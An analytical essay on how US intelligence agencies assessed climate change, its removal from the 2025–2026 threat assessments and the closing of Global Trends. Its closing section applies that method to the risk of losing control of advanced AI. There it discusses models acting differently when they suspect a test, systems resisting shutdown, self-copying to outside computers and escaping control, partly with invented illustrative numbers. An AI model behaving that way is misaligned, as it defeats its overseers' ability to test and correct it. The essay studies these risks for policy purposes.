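In 2021 the main decisions came before the estimate. Biden made climate central to foreign policy in January, and in September he promised to double American climate aid to poor countries, to $11.4 billion a year. The council finished the estimate in October. The estimate's most likely influence, if it had any, was on where the money went, through its list of 11 vulnerable countries. Nobody has published a budget document or memo that shows such an influence. USAID, the main agency for delivering this aid, closed in July 2025.

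The assessments may have had an effect despite the lack of evidence. Officials who read the classified 2008 version may have used it in ways that will become known only when the archives open, and a document can gradually change a department's assumptions without altering any single decision. Even so, the broader result is poor. Hill argues that American policymakers consistently underestimate the risks of climate change and that the federal government currently offers no direction for national adaptation, 18 years after the first assessment.

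The European forecast was perhaps the most useful of the set, because diplomats could not have got the same information from NOAA. An embassy that expected a fight over Germany's borrowing limit could have warned Washington to expect delays. But the forecast was classified, and there is no sign of what its readers did with it.

Forecasts are also harder to score when they prompt action that prevents the predicted harm. If the 2008 assessment had led the United States to pay for wells and grain stores in a country that then got through a drought peacefully, the analysts' prediction of unrest there would count as a mistake. Analysts could avoid this by predicting what would happen both with and without such help.

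## 2025 and 2026: climate change removed from the threat assessments

The US intelligence agencies covered climate change in every Annual Threat Assessment they published from 2009 to 2024, but left it out in March 2025 and March 2026. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, said the reports concentrated on the most serious direct threats. In August 2025 she closed the National Intelligence Council's long-range forecasting group, accusing it of serving a political agenda. Political pressure probably played a part in the omission, because new priorities could explain why climate change lost its own section but not why analysts described the Arctic opening up without mentioning melting ice. The administration has also begun to revise the government's climate science, on which future assessments might depend.

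### Angus King's question

Gabbard presented the 2025 assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 25 March. The senators spent most of the hearing on a group chat in which senior officials, including Gabbard, had discussed a coming attack on Yemen after accidentally adding a journalist. Angus King, an independent from Maine who sits with the Democrats, asked her, "Has global climate change been solved?" He also asked who had decided to leave it out of the assessment when all 11 earlier reports had included it.

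Gabbard answered that she could not speak for earlier decisions and that that year's assessment dealt with direct threats to Americans. She added that for intelligence officers, being aware of their environment was "a given". On that view, the climate is a background condition, and analysts have little reason to write about how it will change.

King then asked whether she had told her staff not to include any finding on climate change. Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* reported that she said she had not. The Daily Caller News Foundation's fuller account, *Angus King Bewildered As Tulsi Gabbard Explains Why ‘Climate Change’ Omitted* (2025), quotes a weaker denial, "I don't recall giving that instruction". She did say she had told her office to focus on the most extreme and critical threats. Analysts who knew the president's views could have inferred from this,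 without a further order, that they should leave climate change out.

Senator Angus King had also raised climate change with an earlier DNI, Dan Coats, whose report, unlike the 2025 assessment, included findings about record warmth. King reads those findings back to Coats in his *King Questions Top Intelligence Officials on Impact of Climate Change*.

News reports differed on how long the agencies had been including climate change. The Center for Climate & Security's *Climate and Security Resources* gives page numbers for climate passages in every assessment from 2009 to 2024 except 2020, when the agencies published none. That makes 15 reports. King's figure of 11 is correct for the reports published since he joined the committee in 2013. Mother Jones' *Senator Grills Tulsi Gabbard on Omission of Climate From Annual Threat Assessment* (2025) gives his figure as 11 years, but the 11 reports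 span 12 years.

*Intelligence community continues to see threat from climate change* (Scholl and Livingston, 2018) also dates the first mention to 2009. In that year's report, the agencies acknowledged that people had not traditionally seen such problems as threats to national security. Coverage was sometimes thin, and the Center for Climate & Security lists four pages for 2009 but only one each for 2011 and 2012. By 2013, "climate change and demographics" had its own subsection (The Center for Climate & Security, 2013).

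### What the agencies still wrote

The climate change section that was later removed fills most of one page in ODNI's *2024 intelligence community annual threat assessment* (2024). The analysts expected climate disasters in poor countries to add to migration and raise the risk of fighting over scarce resources. They also cited a projection that disruption linked to El Niño would cost the world more than $3 trillion in lost output by the end of the decade.

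| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated focus | Mainly the next year | Mainly the next year | Mainly the next year |
| Arrangement | By country and by topic | By hostile actor | Homeland first, then topics and regions |
| Climate change | Its own section | Not named | Not named |
| Extreme weather | Linked to migration, hunger and disease | Not mentioned | One sentence, on migration |
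| The Arctic | Receding sea ice raises the risk of miscalculation | Melting sea ice opens shipping routes | More accessible, with no cause given |
| Infectious disease | Its own section | Discussed mainly under China | One sentence, under Africa |

In Gabbard's first year, analysts could still write that Arctic sea ice was melting, if not why. In a passage on China's economic aims in the 2025 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that "melting sea ice" was creating opportunities for shipping and energy extraction, especially along Russia's northern coast. *Annual Threat Assessment First in Over A Decade to Omit Climate Change* (Sikorsky, 2025) complained that even a text box on Russia and the Arctic did not mention melting ice. That is true of the box, but the passage on China appears five pages earlier.

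In its 2026 threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community no longer mentioned the shrinking Arctic ice. It wrote that China planned to expand its presence in the region "as shipping lanes become more accessible and economically viable". In the same section, it wrote that Russia has 42 icebreakers and is building what could be the most powerful one in the world. A reader who knew nothing about the Arctic might conclude that the icebreakers were opening the lanes. The cause matters for planning, because Russia could run short of money for icebreakers, but the ice will probably keep shrinking whatever Russia spends. An official deciding how many ships the US Coast Guard will need there in 2035 has to know whether icebreakers or melting ice is doing more to open the lanes.

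In the 2026 Arctic section, the passage on China keeps the idea of easier access but drops the reference to ice that explained it, which is some evidence that the omission was deliberate. It could still be an accident, because most of the section is new, apart from two sentences on Russia carried over from the 2025 text box.

The only sentence on weather in the 2026 report is in the chapter on border security, in a list of things that affect migration. The analysts judged that extreme weather was "likely to continue to indirectly drive migration" by making poor countries poorer and hungrier, particularly in Central America. This is the threat-multiplier argument of earlier years without the word "climate". The 2026 report is better on this point than the 2025 report, in which the analysts listed only crime, poverty and political repression as key drivers of migration in the region. But the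 analysts did not say in 2026 whether extreme weather was becoming more common, so an official could not tell whether to expect more migrants.

### The end of Global Trends

On 20 August 2025 Gabbard announced a reorganization of her office called "ODNI 2.0". Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that the office would shrink from nearly 2,000 employees in February to about 1,300, a cut of about 35 percent. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* promised a cut of nearly 50 percent, and ODNI claimed 40 percent in a later list of achievements. Most of the cuts were unrelated to climate. Gabbard also scaled back centres that worked on cyber threats, foreign influence and biological dangers.

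Gabbard abolished the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the National Intelligence Council that looked furthest ahead. According to Sikorsky, these cuts also left the council's work on climate and the environment without a unit to house it. Every four years the group had written *Global Trends*, a public report on the coming decades that the council had published since the late 1990s. Gabbard cancelled the 2025 edition, which the group had already drafted. Her staff had reviewed the draft and accused the group of violating professional standards to promote political aims that conflicted with all of the president's national security priorities.

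The accusation about standards may be justified, because intelligence analysts sometimes use weak sources or hide their assumptions, as the CIA's 1974 studies show. But ODNI has published neither the draft nor the review, so outsiders cannot check. The other accusation doesn't describe an analytic fault, because a forecast of the next 20 years can be inconvenient for a president and still be accurate. The agencies' own standards also forbid analysts to adjust their work to suit a policy.

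The ODNI document does not mention climate change. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* says former officials told The New York Times that the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the series had ever served a political agenda. He is not a neutral witness, since work on the draft had begun under Biden. Still, Gabbard made the accusation, so she should have supplied the evidence.

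A later administration could revive the series, but not quickly. Each edition takes many months, and a new president would first have to rebuild the team.

Gabbard had already dismissed the council's acting chairman and his deputy in May 2025, weeks after the council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. The White House had justified deportations by saying that it was. Gabbard's office accused the two of politicization and leaking. Whether or not that was true, other analysts could see that the council's leaders had been dismissed after it contradicted the president.

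The Climate Security Advisory Council, the partnership between intelligence analysts and government scientists, seems to have expired three weeks before Trump returned to office. Congress had set it to end on 31 December 2024, in a law that Biden signed, and there is no public record of a renewal. If it did expire then, the scientists lost their formal role in reviewing intelligence assessments.

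### Prioritization or politicization

There are respectable reasons for leaving climate change out. In the foreword to the 2026 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community warned against assuming that every problem in the world "directly threatens us or is of equal importance". The National Intelligence Council itself had said in 2008 that most of the harm to the United States would come indirectly, through trouble in other countries. The Director of National Intelligence also works for the president, and voters had just elected one with different priorities.

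The death tolls support Gabbard's ranking too. Rod Schoonover, who once led the council's environmental work, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that leaving climate change out meant ignoring hundreds of American deaths and nearly $200 billion in damage from climate-fuelled disasters in 2024. Some of those disasters would have happened in a cooler world, though perhaps less severely. Synthetic opioids killed more than 52,000 Americans in the 12 months to October 2024, so a DNI who ranked threats by how many Americans they killed that year would also have put drug gangs first, as the agencies did in 2025.

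The 2025 assessment dropped other subjects along with climate change. *US Intelligence's 2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2025), by the law firm Steptoe, describes it as narrower than its predecessors. The agencies arranged it "by actor or perpetrator", which left no obvious place for a danger without one. They also removed the section on health security and put most of what remained about disease in the chapter on China, where they discussed the origin of COVID-19, China's possible responsibility for it, and American dependence on Chinese medicines.

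These arguments support shortening the passage on climate more than removing it. The focus on the coming year can't explain the removal, because the agencies used the same wording in 2024 and still included a full section on climate. They also looked well beyond the coming year in 2026, when they projected that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States would rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and discussed a code-breaking quantum computer, which nobody has built yet.

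The agencies also included Europe's ageing population. In a passage about whether allies can afford to rearm, the analysts wrote that more pensioners and fewer young workers will strain European budgets. Like the harm from climate change, this harm is unintended, develops over decades, and reaches the United States by weakening other governments. The agencies were therefore willing to include a slow, indirect danger with no enemy behind it when they thought it important enough.

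Some climate dangers would have passed Gabbard's test. According to Sikorsky, Russia ran a coordinated disinformation campaign to undermine trust in Poland's government, and China did the same in Spain, after extreme weather in both countries in 2024. These were hostile acts by named states, so they would have fitted a report arranged by actor. The very strong El Niño of late 2026 fell within the one-year horizon of the 2026 report. El Niño forecasts made in March are unreliable, so the analysts could not have known how strong it would be, but they could have included the possibility.

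The evidence for politicization starts with Trump's first term. His 2017 National Security Strategy left out climate change, yet Coats included it in the threat assessment two months later, as Scholl and Livingston noted. The agencies could therefore disagree with the White House in public. Congress had also called climate change "a direct threat" to national security in a defence act that Trump signed in December 2017. In 2025 the president was the same, and the scientific evidence had become stronger.

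The tone of the 2026 report also suggests less distance from the White House. In the first paragraph of the foreword, the agencies credit "President Trump sealing the U.S.–Mexico border" for successful enforcement, and in the second they endorse a point from his latest National Security Strategy. In that strategy, published in December 2025, the administration rejected what it called "climate change" ideology. Just Security has argued that the changes at ODNI and the CIA were more about political control than the quality of analysis.

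In 2019 a leak showed what the White House wanted to cut from Schoonover's testimony. No such direct evidence is public for the 2025 or 2026 assessment. Nobody has published a draft with a climate section crossed out, and no analyst has publicly described being told to remove one. Perhaps the analysts never wrote a climate section, which would leave little evidence. Axios quoted Sikorsky's fear of a "chilling effect", in which officers learn that warnings about climate are unwelcome and stop offering them.

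Prioritization probably explains some of the reduction in climate coverage, and politicization the rest. The best clue to politicization is the omission of ice from a sentence about the Arctic. Leaving out a whole subject saves space and readers' attention, but leaving out two or three words saves neither and makes the analysis worse. The closure of the Strategic Futures Group also suggests politicization, because Gabbard openly gave disagreement with the president's priorities as a reason. Neither is proof, and the agencies may still be doing classified work on climate.

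### Changes to the scientific baseline

A future DNI could put climate change back in the threat assessment with one instruction, but the science behind the assessment may be harder to restore. In 2021 the analysts took their scientific baseline from the IPCC, the federal science agencies and the National Climate Assessment, a report on how climate change affects the United States that the law requires every four years. The government published the fifth edition in 2023.

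In April 2025 the administration dismissed the hundreds of scientists working on the sixth National Climate Assessment. That summer it took down the website that hosted the earlier editions, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said officials were reviewing them and would publish updated versions. A plan to amend the fifth edition followed in 2026. In 2019, supporters of William Happer's White House panel had hoped to discredit the same series.

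Correcting a published report can be legitimate. In 2010 the IPCC corrected its date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers, after glaciologists had found the error and could explain it in public. The fifth National Climate Assessment had gone through public comment and a review by the National Academies. If political appointees choose the changes and the new text avoids such a review, readers should trust it less than the original.

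Intelligence analysts would then have to choose between a politically safer source and a sounder one. Fingar's team gained some political protection in 2008 by using an IPCC report that the US government had reviewed. An analyst who wants the same protection in 2027 would have to cite the amended National Climate Assessment, and might repeat its mistakes in a forecast of drought in Guatemala. The 2023 version would be sounder, but the White House could object, as it did to Schoonover's bureau, that the text did not reflect the administration's position.

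The IPCC's reports remain available, and no American official can edit them. But in January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the panel, so analysts can no longer expect their own government to have approved its latest findings. Federal scientists could still check a draft intelligence assessment, as they did in 2021, but their agencies also answer to Trump.

### Assessments by allies

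Sikorsky has urged other countries to fill the gap, and three American allies had already begun to do so. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, produced a climate risk assessment with the foreign ministry and outside researchers. The German government published it in February 2025, a month before Gabbard's first threat assessment, though Sikorsky dates it to 2024. The German analysts worked openly with climate scientists, much as the Defense Science Board had recommended to the Americans in 2011.

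In January 2026, Britain published a national security assessment on the loss of nature, including forests and coral reefs, and its possible effects on the country's food supply. The subject only partly overlaps with climate change, because people can destroy forests by clearing them as well as by warming the climate.

Australia's intelligence analysts finished an assessment in 2022, but the government has not published it, so foreign officials and outside scientists cannot use or check it. The same problem limited the 2008 American assessment.

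These documents can replace only part of what the United States has stopped publishing. American officials can read the German and British ones for free, and the physical science is the same in every country. But each government studies the places that matter most to it. Germany has good reason to examine North Africa and the Sahel, but little reason to estimate how many Hondurans will reach Texas after a failed harvest. The German and British intelligence services are also smaller than the American ones, and have fewer satellites and agents to find out what other governments are planning.

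### The position in December 2026

The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as Gabbard's permanent successor on 28 July 2026 by 51 votes to 47, on party lines, according to ABC News' *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence* (2026). Roll Call's *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026) describes the office he took over as "hit by job cuts". The next threat assessment, due in early 2027, will be his first. There is no public sign that he plans to restore climate change to it or to revive *Global Trends*.

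Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Their leaders do not appear to have announced plans to require the agencies to cover climate change again. They could add a requirement to the yearly intelligence authorization bill, as House Democrats tried to do in 2007. That bill never became law, but the intelligence chiefs agreed to an assessment anyway. Trump could veto a new requirement, and this time Congress could not count on the DNI to cover climate change without one.

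Even a law would have limited effect, because Congress can require the DNI to address a subject but cannot make an unwilling office do so thoroughly. The 2026 sentence on migration might be enough to comply. The new majority could learn more through its committees, which could request the unpublished *Global Trends* draft and the review that condemned it, and ask analysts under oath whether anyone discouraged them from writing about the climate.

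## What the climate record implies for assessing advanced AI

The US intelligence agencies have published very little about the danger that people could lose control of advanced AI systems. Their 2026 threat assessment treats AI mainly as a contest with China, and the Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would require several studies of AI but no estimate of this danger. The climate estimates offer a method for writing one, which is to take the science from outside the agencies, rate confidence separately for each step of the argument, and list the events that would change the conclusion. This method would produce much weaker results for AI because experts disagree about how serious the danger is, the technology changes within months, and American companies hold most of the evidence.

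### What the agencies and Congress have produced

The AI section of the 2026 threat assessment is about a page long. In it, the U.S. Intelligence Community called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and named China as the most capable competitor, which aims to take the lead by 2030. Much of the rest is about computer chips, the use of AI to choose targets in recent wars, and how AI helps analysts work with very large data sets.

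The analysts addressed control of AI in two sentences. They wrote that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", and that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them widely. In both sentences they recommended keeping control, although intelligence officers usually avoid recommendations. They did not estimate the chance of losing control, use any term from the official probability scale, or give a confidence rating. Yet at the start of the same chapter they wrote that the risks of new technologies "require serious analysis", so they apparently think someone should do that analysis.

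AI still gets more attention than it used to. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the last three assessments and finds AI far more prominent in the latest one, mostly as something that strengthens familiar threats such as China and Russia. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have published anything more detailed.

Congress has been more active on AI, but not on assessing it as a threat that has no hostile actor. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes 11 AI provisions in the bill that the committee sent to the full Senate in August. Several would regulate the agencies' own use of AI, for example by requiring labels on AI output that helps to select people for lethal strikes. Another would require the Director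 of National Intelligence to analyse the risks of exporting AI technology at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants a licence. The provision that comes closest to addressing a threat without an adversary would have the intelligence community's research agency study how the agencies' use of AI could contribute to "inadvertent escalation", in which a crisis grows into a conflict that nobody wanted. The main AI provision in the House version would create a chief AI officer to advise the director, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

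Other measures come closer to the subject but assign the work to the Pentagon or the Energy Department rather than the intelligence agencies. The defence act that Trump signed in December 2025 orders the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AI more advanced than anything now in use. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme. The programme would gather evidence on loss of control, among other dangers.

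### The argument over whether the danger deserves its own assessment

In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, the journalist Ken Klippenstein (2026) found only three passages on AI's dangers in the 2026 assessment, none of them about extinction or superintelligence. He says the agencies see AI as magnifying threats people already face, such as propaganda, fraud and hacking, "and that's basically right". He adds that nearly everyone who warns of catastrophe, or dismisses it, has a financial interest in the answer. He also cites RAND, a research institute with a long history of studying nuclear war, whose analysts described AI as adding "entropy and chaos" to existing problems.

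This argument has the same gap as the one that called climate change a threat multiplier. That label left out the people whom heat would kill directly in a stable country, just as calling AI a multiplier leaves out harm that an AI system might do without any hacker or propagandist behind it. Klippenstein's point about motives is fair, but he infers too much from the agencies' silence. They also said nothing about melting ice in 2026, although it was still melting. Their lack of alarm would be reassuring if analysts had studied the question and found little to worry about, but they have not published such a study.

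Benjamin Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who advised the Biden White House on AI, told the House Intelligence Committee that before the attacks of 11 September 2001 the government failed to take seriously "a threat that did not fit existing categories", and that AI presents a similar challenge. International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026) quotes him, but the remedies it reports are for America to keep its lead and to deny AI capabilities to China, which both fit the existing categories. The opening letter of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) also keeps to those categories. In it, members list terrorists, adversary nations, cyber actors and criminal organisations as the possible sources of a threat, but do not include accidents.

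Some officials are more worried than the published assessments suggest. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reported on a survey in which dozens of current and former government officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 percent or more. That count does not show how common the view is among officials, but it does suggest that the agencies would find people willing to argue for it if they held a meeting of analysts to debate an estimate.

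### What carries over from climate

Intelligence analysts are no more qualified to judge machine learning than oceanography, so they would again have to rely on outside scientists for their baseline. In 1974 the CIA made the mistake of relying on one committed scientist. An analyst assessing AI could repeat that mistake by relying on one famous researcher, whether that researcher expects disaster or finds the idea absurd. It would be safer to do what the National Intelligence Council did in 2021, when it had scientists from several institutions review its draft climate assessment.

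Rating each step separately is even more useful for AI than it was for climate. An analyst may have good evidence that AI systems are becoming more capable, but very little evidence about whether people could regain control of one that escaped. A single rating would hide that difference. The Senate bill would write the agencies' analytic standards, including the rules on expressing probability and confidence, into law, so Congress could object if an estimate about AI did not follow them.

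An administration could also drop AI from threat assessments for political reasons. In 2024 the heads of three agencies discussed AI-generated propaganda when they presented the threat assessment to Congress. According to Defense One, the 2026 report and hearing did not meaningfully mention AI in disinformation or election interference, after the administration closed a State Department office and pressed social media companies to stop moderating such content. As with climate change, the subject disappeared from the report even though the activity continued.

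Jay Clayton, the director the council answers to, has a second job as the White House's AI czar. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described that job as running broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. This is a new complication, because the council's advantage over the State Department in 2008 was that it had no policy to defend, and Clayton now has one.

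The pressure on AI analysts could therefore go either way. A reassuring estimate would suit a White House that wants America to stay ahead in AI. But *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that Clayton's AI task force was focusing on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, and that he had received mostly good reviews in Washington so far. A frightening estimate would support the task force's work. Climate analysts under the same president had reason to fear giving only alarming estimates, not reassuring ones.

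Even the vocabulary is political. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. An analyst who uses the official term for existing AI will struggle to write that such a system does not exist yet. A clear estimate would have to describe systems by what they can do, such as whether they can run for a month without human help.

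### Where the comparison fails

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to an IPCC report on AI. Its second edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and more than 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers. It is a good source on what AI systems could do at the time and which safeguards had worked in tests. The experts reported that AI systems had shown early signs of abilities relevant to loss of control, but not enough to make it possible, and that researchers disagreed widely about how likely it would become.

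An analyst can't use that disagreement as the council used the IPCC. In 2021 the council could start from a forecast that the world would reach 1.5°C around 2030, because climate models rest on well-tested physics and decades of measurements. No such theory predicts what an AI system will do when it is ten times more capable. Governments also approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, which gave Fingar some political cover in 2008. They don't approve the AI report that way, so an American analyst could not tell a critical White House that its own officials had accepted the text.

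Experts disagree too widely about AI for the council to repeat its 2021 practice of setting aside small minorities at both ends of the climate debate, because neither end of the AI debate is small. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only about 15 percent of the people invited replied, and the survey is three years old, but a view held by so many specialists is hardly marginal. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Bengio, is among the best-known sceptics. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's AI research group, called the idea of extinction "massively, colossally dumb", as Klippenstein recalls.

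An estimate of risk can depend heavily on which experts the analysts leave out. Suppose that, in a panel of 100 experts, 40 put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent, 30 at 5 percent and 30 at 30 percent.

| Experts included | Average estimate | Official term |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10.5% | very unlikely |
| Without the 30 most worried | 2.2% | almost no chance |
| Without the 40 least worried | 17.5% | very unlikely |

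Leaving out one group or the other changes the average eightfold. Readers who see only the average also can't tell that most of the panel thinks it is badly wrong. Honest reporting would present the groups separately, with each group's reasons and the evidence that would change its mind.

Intelligence estimates may also take too long to produce for a subject that changes as fast as AI. Biden's climate estimate took almost nine months, during which the climate barely changed. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. If they are right, such a system could be built before the agencies approved an estimate that took nine months. The forecast may prove too early, but an estimate with a 20-year horizon that is reviewed once and never updated is the wrong product for this subject.

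Climate scientists publish their data, but AI companies know far more about their unreleased systems than outsiders do. In a June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump encouraged developers to give the government early access to advanced models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that he requested access 30 days before release, compared with 90 in earlier drafts. Thirty days is enough to run many tests, but not to learn how a system behaves over months of use. A company may also use a model internally for some time before releasing it.

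The agencies have other ways to learn from the companies. In a memo the same month, the president told ODNI and the FBI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with them, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wants to let intelligence staff work temporarily at technology firms and to have counterintelligence officials ask AI developers for information. But those requests would cover foreign theft, sabotage and misuse. Developers would answer them voluntarily, and the committee's bill states that the director has no power to issue subpoenas. A company that saw one of its models evade a safeguard would have no duty under these provisions to tell an analyst.

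Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch, as critics of the CIA's climate centre argued. If an AI company misreads a private test, and an intelligence analyst repeats the mistake in a classified paper, very few people will be able to notice.

The most awkward difference between climate change and AI is where the danger would come from. In 2021 the council looked only at effects abroad, which left out part of the subject. Applied to AI, the same rule would exclude the main object of study, because the leading developers are American. Analysts could write about a Chinese laboratory that lost control of a system but would have to ignore the same accident in California. The Senate bill would tighten the restriction by limiting the legal definition of "national intelligence" to intelligence about foreign threats.

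There are good reasons for that restriction. In the 1970s the Senate's Church Committee showed that the agencies had spied on American citizens, and few people would want the CIA collecting secrets from American firms in the name of safety. It would be better to divide the work. A civilian body with a legal right to see test results, such as the Energy Department programme in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, could assess American systems. The council could assess foreign laboratories, the theft of American models, and how other governments would react to an accident. Someone would then have to combine the two sets of assessments, which nobody did for the climate reports of October 2021.

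### A danger with some intentions in it

Climate change is a threat without an adversary, but AI only partly fits that description because people can also misuse it on purpose. The Senate committee reports that foreign adversaries have used American AI to run hacking campaigns, produce propaganda and design weapons. Assessing such misuse means judging what an enemy can do and wants to do, which is ordinary intelligence work that the agencies are well equipped for.

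States and companies also race one another, and their decisions depend partly on what they believe about their rivals. If the council published a judgment that China was a year from a major breakthrough, American companies might cut short their safety tests to stay ahead. Chinese officials who read it might speed up as well. Assessments of rainfall do not carry this risk, because they have no effect on the rain. Analysts could reduce the risk by classifying their estimate of a rival's progress, but outside experts could not then check it.

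AI systems can also behave differently when they appear to be observed. Testers have seen models write, while working on a task, that it may be a test.

Such a remark doesn't establish that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. The suspicion matters only if it changes behaviour and is less common in real use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model breaks its rules in 1 percent of tasks when it suspects a test and 10 percent when it does not. If it suspects a test 95 percent of the time in the laboratory, testers will see it break the rules in about 1.5 percent of tasks. If it suspects a test only 20 percent of the time in ordinary use, the real rate will be 8.2 percent, more than five times what the testers saw. Running more tests of the same kind would make the laboratory estimate more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

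An advanced AI system may behave differently when it is being observed, a problem that intelligence analysts have faced with other targets but climate scientists have not. In 1998 Indian engineers hid their preparations for a nuclear test by working when American satellites were not overhead, and the CIA missed them. Analysts trained on such cases know to ask what the target knows about their methods, and to look for evidence it would not expect them to have. With an AI system, that evidence might be records of ordinary use or measurements of activity inside the model. This may be the most useful skill intelligence officers could bring to assessing AI, although the comparison does not show that a model has plans as a government does.

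### An outline estimate of loss of control

The outline below applies the 2021 format to AI. Its judgments and numbers are all invented to test the format.

The estimate covers the possibility that, by the end of 2029, an AI system will act for at least 30 days against the wishes of the people responsible for it, despite their efforts to stop it, and cause at least 1,000 deaths or $100 billion of damage. It includes systems built in the United States and excludes deliberate misuse, which needs a separate estimate.

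The analysts use the *International AI Safety Report* as their baseline for the state of the science, and update it with test results from AI companies and from government testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. They do not repeat the tests.

**Causal links.** The chance of each link assumes that all the earlier ones have happened.

| Link | Best estimate | Plausible range | Confidence | Reason for the rating |
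|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build a system that could run for weeks without help and resist a shutdown | 70% | 40–95% | Moderate | Tests measure many of the skills needed, but nobody knows which are enough |
| Such a system pursues an aim its developers would want to stop | 30% | 3–80% | Low | Behaviour in tests may not match behaviour in use |
| The developers' safeguards fail to stop it early | 30% | 5–70% | Low | Companies hold most of the evidence on their safeguards |
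| People fail to regain control within 30 days | 20% | 2–60% | Low | There is no past case to learn from |
| The harm reaches the threshold | 50% | 20–90% | Low to moderate | Past cyberattacks and power cuts are a partial guide |

Multiplying the best estimates gives 0.6 percent. The official scale has no term for a probability that small, because its lowest band starts at 1 percent. The analysts would have to leave the judgment out, round it up, or break the rules and print a number. Printing a number would be the best choice.

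The range is a worse problem. Multiplying the low figures gives about one chance in 400,000, and multiplying the high ones gives 29 percent. The highest result is about 120,000 times the lowest, compared with about 80 times in the similar example about drought and civil war. A president could not tell from this whether to treat the danger as a remote possibility or as the government's most urgent problem.

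In the drought example, the analysts were unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at every step. For AI they might well be, because nearly every step depends on one unknown, how capable the system is. If it is only slightly more capable than today's systems, safeguards might miss it 10 percent of the time and people might then fail to recover control 5 percent of the time, a combined probability of 0.5 percent. If it is far more capable than its developers, the figures might be 70 and 60 percent, or 42 percent combined. Analysts could write a separate chain for each level of capability. This would show how much the estimate depends on capability, but readers would still need to know which level to expect.

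American policy also affects a middle step in the chain. In 2008 the analysts could ignore emissions policy because it would hardly alter the climate of 2030, but a law on AI safeguards could have an effect within a year. If it cut the chance that safeguards fail from 30 to 10 percent, the final figure would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 percent. Analysts could publish estimates with and without the law, but a reader would reasonably take that as advice to pass it. If they published only one, they would be predicting whether Congress and their own president will enact the law.

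**Events that would change the estimate.** This part of the 2021 format survives best, because it doesn't require anyone to agree on the probability.

| Event | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| A model copies itself to outside computers without permission and keeps running for a week | Higher chance of a capable system and of failed safeguards |
| Several independent laboratories show that models behave equally well whether or not they suspect a test | Lower chance of an unwanted aim, and more confidence in the rating |
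| A leading developer skips its own safety tests to keep up with a rival | Higher chance that safeguards fail |
| Capability stops improving for 18 months | Lower chance of a sufficiently capable system by 2029 |
| The United States and China agree on limits that each can verify | Lower chance of a capable system and of failed safeguards |

A sceptic and a pessimist could agree on this list in advance, then see whose view events support. The council could review it every three months without reopening the whole estimate. Some of the events would be public, but secret sources could help detect others, especially an accident in a foreign laboratory that a government wanted to hide. The Soviet Union said nothing about Chernobyl until monitors in Sweden detected the radiation. A Chinese AI system that escaped its developers' control for a week and was then shut down might leave no trace abroad,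 so an intelligence agency might be the only outsider with a chance of finding out.
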